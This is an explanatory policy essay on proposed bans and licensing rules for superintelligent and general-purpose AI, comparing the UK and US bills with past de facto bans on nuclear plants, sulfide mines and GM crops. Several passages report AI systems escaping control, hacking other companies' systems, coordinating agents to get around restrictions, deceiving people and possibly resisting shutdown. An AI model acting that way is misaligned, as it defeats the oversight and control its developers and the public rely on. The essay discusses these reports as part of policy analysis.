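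Individuals who break the main prohibitions, including the ban on automated research, could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with a further daily fine if the offence continues. The court would also have to order the models, data and equipment involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Failing to take the prescribed precautions would be a lesser offence, punishable by a fine set by the Home Secretary. Clause 20 of the draft mistakenly attaches this fine to subsection 13(7), which covers reviewing the assessment, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence.

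### What would happen to assistants on sale in Britain

Existing assistants would mostly stay on the market. The bill would take effect three months after becoming law, and criminal laws do not normally apply to work finished before they take effect. Clause 38 also limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom, so an American company would commit no offence by training its model wholly in the United States. The ban on operating and deploying systems applies only to superintelligence as clause 3 defines it.

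Clause 29 provides another way to remove an assistant. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a precursor skill in an AI system had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could require the company to restrict the system or stop using it, even if the company had broken no rule. Each direction would last at most six months, but the Home Secretary could renew it after explaining why to Parliament. The government would have to consider whether a milder measure, such as switching off an assistant's internet access, would be enough.

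The bill would therefore constrain the next generation of assistants more than the current one. British developers could still make their models better at medicine, translation or tax law, provided that they could do so without also making forbidden improvements in the four skills. If they could not, the bill would nearly freeze the capabilities of general models in Britain, though it would still not ban general-purpose AI itself.

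The bill has little chance of passing. ControlAI published the text on 7 September, and Sobel then introduced it as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. Such bills usually fail without government support but can raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It left open narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

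Supporters have other reasons to keep pressing. Sobel has written that he belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a wider demand than this bill. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, including a "power to stop". Something like clause 29 could therefore survive in a later government bill even if the ban does not.

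### How the American definition changed

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

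The first definition could easily have covered a product that was already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. A system that matches people at most intellectual work would meet the test even if it surpassed them at nothing. Adding filters would not have exempted it, since other people can often remove them easily. The sponsors' documents were inconsistent, because their press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

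The sponsors introduced a narrower definition on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Under the earlier definition, matching people across a broad range of domains was enough. The second definition remains, and covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

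Even under the narrower version, it is arguable whether current models are prohibited, because the answer depends on which humans a court compares them with. A leading assistant probably writes code, translates Portuguese and explains contract law better than an average adult, so some assistants may already count as superintelligent by that comparison. They would have a much harder time beating the best specialist in each field, so that standard would give companies more room before they reach the limit.

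### The pause and the approvals

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. ControlAI chose the same figure for its training licence. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers could not meet these conditions themselves. If the president did not nominate anyone to run the department, or Congress gave it too little money, the pause could continue for years.

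Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is the part of the bill closest to a bounded-operation requirement. The department could ask companies to declare what a system was for and show that it stayed within limits, or ask only for safety tests. Whether an assistant that answers questions on any subject could get approval would depend on these rules, which the department would write only after the bill became law.

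The pause applies to development, so by itself it would leave existing assistants on sale. A separate part of the bill is a greater threat to them.

### The six precursor traits

Del Schlangen set out this threat in November 2026 in Reason, a libertarian magazine. As introduced, S. 5493 bans superintelligence and any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and companies may not use such a system internally. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

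Together, Reason and Roll Call describe five of the six traits: automating AI research, hacking into computers, helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors named in their announcement as a dangerous ability the bill would ban.

Schlangen notes that the sponsors, in the press release accompanying the bill, said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, he argues, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. He also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intentional violations, and that the bill would ban systems for what they could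 do rather than for harm they have done.

A press release is weak evidence of how a court would apply a law. Politicians who want to ban a technology have reason to describe it as dangerous, while a judge would look at the bill's wording and the particular model's abilities. Each trait is therefore worth checking against other evidence.

Schlangen's argument is strongest on hacking. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. A company that has admitted this would find it hard to argue that its model lacks the ability. It could add safeguards around the model to stop it from hacking, but this deployment-level bound would not obviously help, because the bill also bans possession and the company would still have the model.

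The case on automated research is good but less certain. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. He accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that deciding whether a system automates research requires no such judgement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would disagree, because he distinguishes delegating tasks to AI from automating them, and automating tasks from automating the whole process of research. He notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's own scale was still at 0%. The bill refers to automating "the process", which supports his distinction. But it also covers systems that greatly accelerate the process, and a prosecutor would need to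 prove only one of the two. The leading models would be at serious risk of being prohibited, but a small model used to draft emails would not.

Help with weapons is harder to judge because the result depends on what the model's help is compared with. A chemistry textbook gives some help to a beginner and none to a weapons scientist. The sponsors pointed out that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, but they did not name the system, and their example would not show that every leading assistant could do the same. A specialised biology model might have the trait more clearly than a general assistant, so this part of the list could prohibit some narrow AI but not all general-purpose AI.

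The trait of deceiving humans covers far more systems. Pinsent Masons mentions a recent disclosure in which an AI tool used deceptive practices to reach its objective, but less sophisticated systems can deceive people too. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, and a narrow poker program wins partly by bluffing. Without further qualification, the law would ban both along with the most advanced models. The British draft avoids much of this problem by covering only manipulation that the system can carry out independently and that leads people to harmful actions.

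A system's ability to modify its own functions could mean several things. A model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, so on a strict reading most assistants would lack this trait. But an agent that can write programs may also be able to rewrite its own tools or instructions, and perhaps train a modified copy of itself. Stan describes this ability as a warning sign, which sounds much milder than a ban. Roll Call and Reason, however, both describe a prohibition on systems with any of the traits.

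The sponsors' evidence is weakest on resisting shutdown. They described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That is a serious failure of containment, but evading restrictions differs from preventing someone from switching a system off.

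Schlangen therefore has a strong case that the bill would prohibit at least some leading models, since one trait is enough to make a model illegal. The case covers all general-purpose AI only if courts read the deception trait literally. Otherwise, a modest assistant that could not hack, help with weapons or speed up AI research could remain general and legal. The September summary also told the new agency to supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the sponsors seem to have expected that companies could repair some models instead of destroying them. Companies would then have to show that the capabilities were gone, and the evidence for that is often poor.

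### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Other critics object to the ban without claiming that it would make current products illegal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, responded to the announcement before the sponsors had released the text. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that companies should do safety research while developing more capable systems. He added that China would not stop advancing AI just because the United States did.

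This objection concerns the future progress that would be lost, and it would apply even to a perfectly drafted ban, so it does little to establish whether a general assistant could comply. Castro's statement treats the bill as a ban on future advances, whereas Schlangen argues that the bill would cover systems companies already have. If Schlangen is right, ITIF understated the loss.

Some people who want more regulation also think the bill is too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach"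 was necessary.

Casar came closest to answering the charge that the bill bans today's AI in September, two months before Schlangen's article. He said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This describes the pause fairly, since the pause has a computing threshold. It does not address the ban on precursor traits, for which the published accounts mention no such threshold.

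The sponsors have a better reply, though it concedes much of Schlangen's point. They argue that the leading companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous to operate safely, but have carried on even though the models have now escaped their control. On this view, the law should cover some existing systems because those systems are the reason for the law. Casar came close to saying this when he announced the bill. He said that companies had built "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and in the next sentence called on Congress to ban AI systems that are too powerful to control.

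Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. In these statements, both argued for a ban on superintelligence but did not discuss whether the precursor traits set the right limit.

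That line matters because of the penalties. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the news site Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business. A cautious company might therefore withdraw an assistant even if its lawyers thought the company would probably win in court.

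### A narrower American bill

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered its chances poor in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

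In a podcast interview in November, Casar suggested a smaller replacement, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said the bill might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But that bill uses the term recursive self-improvement only once, as Schlangen notes, and never defines it. The new bill would need its own definition, and copying the first precursor trait would bring back the dispute over what counts as automating research.

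Narayanan thinks that self-improvement without human involvement is a more workable target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence. A law that prohibited only this process could require people to keep control of important research decisions, much as clause 14 of the British draft does. Companies could still sell general assistants, including ones that help with AI research, as long as they did not let the assistants run the research on their own.

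## When does a condition that no one can meet become a ban?

A rule that forbids nothing by name can still demand proof that nobody can yet give. Legislators wrote such rules long before anyone proposed licensing AI. California made new nuclear plants wait until there was a way to dispose of their waste, and Wisconsin made mining companies identify clean mines elsewhere before they could dig. European governments held up genetically modified crops without a written ban. These cases help distinguish a strict standard from a de facto ban, a rule whose conditions nobody covered by it can meet in practice.

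### Nuclear plants and their waste

Used nuclear fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. In 1976 California barred its Energy Commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of this waste. The state legislature could then overturn the finding. The law's current text, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

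A utility could not meet this condition by itself, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method. The commission would have had to refuse every plant, however well designed.

Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law overrode the state's, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense. The Court said a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But California said its reason was economic, because without a disposal site, spent fuel could fill the storage pools and force reactors to shut down, at unpredictable cost. The Court accepted this, even though the law began as an alternative to a ballot measure that was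 openly about safety.

The justices gave two reasons for not looking into California's real motive. Legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. And the state could have halted nuclear construction anyway by refusing plants one at a time, because Congress had left the states enough power for nuclear development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons". Two justices agreed with the result but would also have allowed a state to ban new plants out of fear of a meltdown.

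The Court therefore did not treat the difficulty of meeting the condition as a legal flaw. Its discussion of whether the utilities had sued too early is more useful for recognising a ban. Neither utility had an application pending, but the Court let them challenge the disposal condition because it already affected them. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing notice that it intended to apply. The Court declined to rule on a neighbouring section, under which the commission would decide plant by plant whether there was enough temporary storage for spent fuel, because nobody knew whether the commission would find any plant's storage inadequate. It also thought that requirements to supply information would deter builders much less than a moratorium.

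Fifty years later, nobody has met the disposal condition, and the prohibition remains in force. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a bill on nuclear power, the Energy Commission has never made the finding, and the federal government has not licensed a repository for spent fuel, although the law required it to start accepting the fuel by 1998. No company has proposed a new plant in California since those already seeking permits in 1976. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that legislators had changed the bill from a repeal of the moratorium into a study. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, and the study is due by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026).

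The law may no longer be the main obstacle. Ralph Cavanagh, who represented an environmental group in negotiating the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, said in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no Californian power company had shown "the slightest interest" in building more plants at that cost. At the start, though, the trial court found that the two utilities would revive their plans if it struck down the disposal condition and certain other provisions. Nobody can be sure how much the law matters today, because companies have little reason to plan a plant that the state cannot certify.

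### "Prove it first" in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's 1998 law applied to mines in sulfide ore, which can release acid into nearby water. It passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the Assembly 91 to 6, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*. The law's text, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Moratorium on issuance of permits for mining of sulfide ore bodies* (2017), required an applicant to identify a mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or heavy metals, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without doing so. Pollution meant any violation of environmental law, and a settlement counted as a violation even if the company admitted nothing.

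The law was looser in other ways. *1997 Act 171*, from the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, explains that the two examples could be different mines. They also did not have to resemble the proposed mine, since the legislature had repeatedly rejected amendments requiring similar geology. So a company could offer a mine in the Arizona desert as evidence for one in the forests of northern Wisconsin.

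Nicolet Minerals, which wanted to mine zinc, copper and lead near the town of Crandon, submitted three examples in January 1999: a working gold mine in California, a closed gold mine in northern Canada and a closed copper mine in Arizona. In May 2002 the department ruled that the Arizona mine did not yet qualify. The department had no reason to think the mine had polluted anything, but there was "simply not enough information" about the years since closure. An administrative law judge was supposed to make the final decision on all three, but the company's owner, BHP Billiton, sold the project by April 2003. ZNetwork's *Crandon Mine Update, Wisconsin*, an article sympathetic to the mine's opponents, links the sale to the failure of the examples. It also notes that local opposition had stalled mining of the deposit since 1976, so the law was only one of the obstacles.

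Regulators never issued a final determination under Wisconsin's mining moratorium law, according to WPR's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium*, so nobody found out whether a company could satisfy it. Two environmental groups that supported the law described it differently. The Sierra Club called it "a moratorium in name only", a permit condition that any company was free to try to meet. Clean Wisconsin credits it with helping to prevent the Crandon mine.

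Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a state legislator, signed its repeal in 2017. He said that mining technology had improved since 1998 and that new mines would bring jobs. The law made it hard for companies to win approval on the basis of such improvements. A mine could qualify as an example only ten years after it closed, so its methods were always at least that old. A company with a cleaner method would have had to wait for someone elsewhere to build a mine with it, exhaust the mine, close it and monitor the water for ten years. If every state and province had passed the same law, nobody could have opened the new mine needed as an example.

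The repeal passed the Senate by 19 votes to 14 and the Assembly by 53 to 38. According to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*, regulators must instead find that the proposed mine's technology can comply with environmental law, which an applicant can work on. The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134* shows that the repeal also relaxed other rules, including a requirement to keep a clean-up fund forever. Even so, companies did not rush to open mines. The Wisconsin DNR's *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin* covers deposits that companies are exploring and mines that have recently closed. Drilling began at one of these deposits, Bend, in February 2026.

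### The crops that nobody refused

From late 1998 until 2004, no application for a genetically modified crop completed the European Union's main approval procedure, although no law had suspended that procedure. In June 1999, five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 its panel in the EC–Biotech case found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003.

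There was no written ban, so the panel looked at intentions and conduct. It asked whether the five governments or the European Commission meant to prevent final approvals, and whether they carried out that intention through their actions or omissions. It was enough that officials blocked final approvals, even if applications could still move through the earlier stages.

The panel found that the EU had broken a duty to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". It took that phrase to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, so a long wait was not a breach if the regulator had good reasons for it. But the panel did not accept that evolving science or the prospect of new legislation justified delaying every final decision. A regulator with incomplete evidence could still refuse an application or approve it with conditions. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

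This was a ruling on trade law, so it does not set a general standard for domestic licensing, but it does show a danger that is easy to miss when reading a statute. An official can keep studying an application without deciding it, and the applicant can do much less about that than about a refusal, which they can answer or appeal.

### California's AI bill and the certificate

The closest AI case is SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous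 capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for later changes, such as someone removing the model's safeguards or giving it new tools. A developer that made a positive determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

This was a model-level deny-list, and the developer would have been vouching for a model that did not exist yet. The developer could take a shortcut if the model would perform worse than an earlier one already considered safe, but this could not help the company building the world's most capable model.

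Industry groups said developers were in "a perpetual catch-22", because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had ruled out the dangers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied that the groups had misread the bill. Developers had to determine *whether* they could certify the model, and those who could not were still allowed to train it if they guarded the weights against theft, were able to shut the model down, followed official guidance and wrote a detailed safety protocol. They could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The committee expected most developers to use this alternative. The critics were probably right that hardly any developer could certify a leading model, but they were wrong to conclude that the bill would have stopped training.

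CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, also counted potential criminal liability among what it considered the bill's excessive penalties. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* discusses the claim that developers would have to "prove" their models safe and could go to jail for a mistake. Perjury requires knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake would not have been perjury. The bill also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model until it complied.

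Legislators nonetheless softened the text in stages. A marked-up draft on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and required developers to provide reasonable assurance instead of reasonably excluding the possibility of danger. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed amendments that removed the exemption. The committee said the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban models above a computing threshold. Legislators then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

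That last change mattered because assurance concerns the result, and a developer can act carefully even if it cannot predict everything a model will be able to do. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. It still prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. Anthropic, which had suggested some of the changes, told the governor in August that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Because Anthropic was one of the main companies the bill covered, its statement is evidence that the requirements were not impossible to meet.

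Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He did not argue in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that companies would be unable to comply.

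Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, state whether outside evaluators took part, and regularly send a state agency their assessments of risks from using models internally. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A company can meet these reporting duties even when the results are alarming, as long as it reports them honestly. In the Supreme Court's terms, SB 53 is much closer to a requirement to supply information than to a moratorium.

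### Five questions about a condition

These cases suggest five questions for deciding whether a condition is a de facto ban:

- Can anyone covered by the rule comply now?
- If not, is there a known route to compliance, and can applicants take it themselves?
- Who judges whether they have complied, and does that person have to decide?
- Does the rule lapse after a time, or adapt as knowledge improves?
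- What did its authors intend?

A rule that at least one company can meet is a strict standard for the others. If no company can meet it, the most important question is whether applicants can work towards meeting it, as they would for a hard exam. California's utilities could not build a national waste repository however hard they tried. Even when people can work towards a condition, progress may be slow. Engineers had studied burying waste in salt deposits long before 1983, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants.

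A standard that companies can meet can still become a ban, depending on who judges compliance, as the five European governments showed. An expiry date limits the damage if the drafters misjudged what would become possible, because legislators then have to vote to keep the rule. California's nuclear law has no expiry date, and in 2026 its opponents obtained only a study.

Intention is the weakest guide to a rule's effect. The Wisconsin legislators may have wanted to set a high standard, impose a ban, or simply cast a popular vote, but the Crandon project would have faced the same condition in each case. The Supreme Court avoided the question of intention for a similar reason. Intention matters more when officials have wide discretion, since it suggests how they will use that discretion. The panel in EC–Biotech relied on intention because there was no written rule.

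### Applying the questions to bounded-operation rules

Whether a bounded-operation requirement amounts to a ban on general-purpose AI depends on whether developers of general-purpose AI could comply with it. A chess program or a spam filter could meet almost any such requirement, so the rule would not ban AI as a whole. California's law similarly stopped new nuclear power stations without banning power stations in general.

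No research would help developers of general models comply with a model-level allow-list, because such a list excludes those models by definition. The list would be a more complete ban than California's ban on new nuclear plants, which would end if the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste.

A model-level deny-list, such as the safety case that ControlAI wants, is much closer to the nuclear law because, as ControlAI's Andrea Miotti concedes, nobody has yet produced the proof such a rule requires. AI companies are better placed than the utilities were, since they can do the research themselves and would have an enormous financial incentive to succeed. But nuclear engineers knew roughly what a repository would look like, whereas nobody has established what would count as sufficient proof about a general model. Until someone does, a strict version of this rule would be a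 de facto ban of unknown duration on new general models.

The catch-22 complaint is also stronger here than against SB 1047, because ControlAI's regulator brief offers no alternative for a developer who cannot write the safety case before training. If the regulator accepted arguments based on safeguards, as the brief's wording may allow, those arguments could serve the same purpose as the precautions in SB 1047. But if the regulator never found them good enough, it could halt approvals indefinitely.

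Rules for products are easier to meet than rules for models. A deployment-level allow-list would ban general assistants while leaving the models behind them legal. A deployment-level deny-list would ban general assistants only if the regulator set a failure rate that no company could show it had met. A rule that tolerated no failures would have that effect, even if its text did not refer to generality.

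The pause in the American bill of 2026 has the same weakness as California's nuclear law, because only the government could end it.

Legislators can show that they want a strict standard rather than a ban by stating what evidence is sufficient, offering an alternative to developers who cannot yet produce it, giving the regulator a deadline for each decision, and making the rule expire unless they renew it. These measures would not keep a model-level allow-list from amounting to a ban, but they would make a deny-list much harder to use as an indefinite ban.

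## Do the advocates want to stop general-purpose AI?

A licence condition that no developer can meet is a drafting mistake if its advocates want to regulate general-purpose AI, but it may serve their purpose if they want to stop it. Advocates differ on how much they want to stop. ControlAI says its target is superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, would also stop general systems that match human experts and can act without supervision, at least until developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose case does not rest on the risk of extinction, want researchers to stop pursuing general intelligence and work on defined tasks instead.

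### Twenty years without superintelligence

Andrea Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that *A Narrow Path* dealt with "one key threat", superintelligence. In the plan's first phase, countries would pass laws intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. In the second, they would set up international institutions so that the laws survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design. ControlAI presents the halt as temporary because it hopes to end up with very powerful AI under human control.

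ControlAI's rules cover much more than superintelligence, because the ban on unbounded AIs applies to any system without a safety case. The reason is that developers could build a superintelligence by accident if, as Miotti says, they cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they finish training it. A rule that covered only superintelligence would then apply too late. A margin of safety makes sense, but this one would probably cover the next generation of general assistants. Someone could share ControlAI's aim and still object to what its rules would stop.

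*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a treaty proposal from late 2024, would leave narrow AI unaffected and let labs develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, or one loss of control in 50,000 years. The proposal gives this as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control to support this figure by observation alone. Running 150,000 copies for a year would not be equivalent, because copies of a model share the same flaws and might all fail together. The evidence would have to come from how the system is built, and nobody can yet supply that for a large general model. So although the proposal would allow general AI that met the threshold, it would probably stop new general models for now.

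### Aguirre's gate

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre defines the three properties he uses to set his limit. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 does not.

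At present only humans combine all three at a high level, according to Aguirre, and he thinks the most acute risks come from machines that would. He reads the letters AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". The "gate" is his image for the rules that would keep developers from building such machines. They include a licensing system with five risk tiers:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
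|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one, such as GPT-4 or AlphaFold | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing the same, plus controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
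| RT-4 | Models that also exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only RT-4 is an outright ban, and it would last until countries agreed to lift the cap. It is based on computing power because Aguirre wants the limits on superintelligence to be as unambiguous as possible, and regulators can count operations. When he published the essay in March 2025, no company had trained a model with enough computing power to reach the cap.

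RT-3 is formally a licence, but Aguirre does not expect companies to qualify soon. He thinks the superhuman general AI they are pursuing would be "inherently uncontrollable". He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. He hopes, and thinks it likely, that companies will "simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. By "full AGI" he means a system that does essentially all intellectual work at least as well as the top human experts. RT-3 starts lower, at expert performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would also cover systems well short of full AGI.

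Aguirre would still allow many general systems. Developers could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used at most a tenth of the computing power the caps allow, or that it is guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Passive systems mainly provide information and leave people to act on it, and Aguirre calls the general ones "oracles". A chatbot that answered legal and medical questions as well as a specialist, but could not act by itself, would fall into RT-2 and need a safety case and audits. He would also allow general systems at human but not superhuman level, and larger systems that combine several AI components with ordinary software in a way people can follow. Narrow systems would not always face lighter rules, since he suggests a higher tier for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive.

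### Where the gate would close today

It may be difficult to keep an oracle passive. A developer can often turn a chat model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run repeatedly, and a system that is easy to convert this way counts as autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote to *Keep The Future Human* that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that others can't make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan badly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. If neither works, most highly capable general models would fall into RT-3, whatever their developers intended.

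AI has also advanced since Aguirre drew up the tiers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. An assistant that can write and test software for hours without supervision is probably strong in all three properties. In March 2025 Aguirre could present the gate as something companies had not yet reached, but some of the leading products of late 2026 may already be past it. Their developers would have to produce the RT-3 guarantees or make the products less autonomous. The requirements would still allow general chatbots, but probably not the most capable agents, at least until the science improved.

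Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*. He describes it as more centralised and more reliant on categorical prohibitions than his own plan, and thinks it would take even more political will. So he would accept a stricter policy than his own tiers.

### Systems too vague to test

Gebru and Torres make a different argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher. They argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. To test a heart monitor, for example, an engineer needs to know which signals it should detect, in which patients, and how often it may miss one. Nobody can specify all this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so passing a set of tests is little evidence that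 it is safe in uses the tests left out. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to choose "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes the paper's goal as "well-defined and well-scoped systems".

This argument applies as much to a mediocre assistant that gives a patient the wrong dose as to a very capable AI. Gebru and Torres are hostile to much of the movement that worries about extinction. They trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics through several movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, and say that people in this tradition use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. This history doesn't help settle whether engineers can test a general system, since a goal can have ugly origins and still be testable. The engineering argument has to be judged separately, and it holds up fairly well.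 It is consistent with the review by Hong and colleagues, which found no precise rules in any of the safety tests for general-purpose agents.

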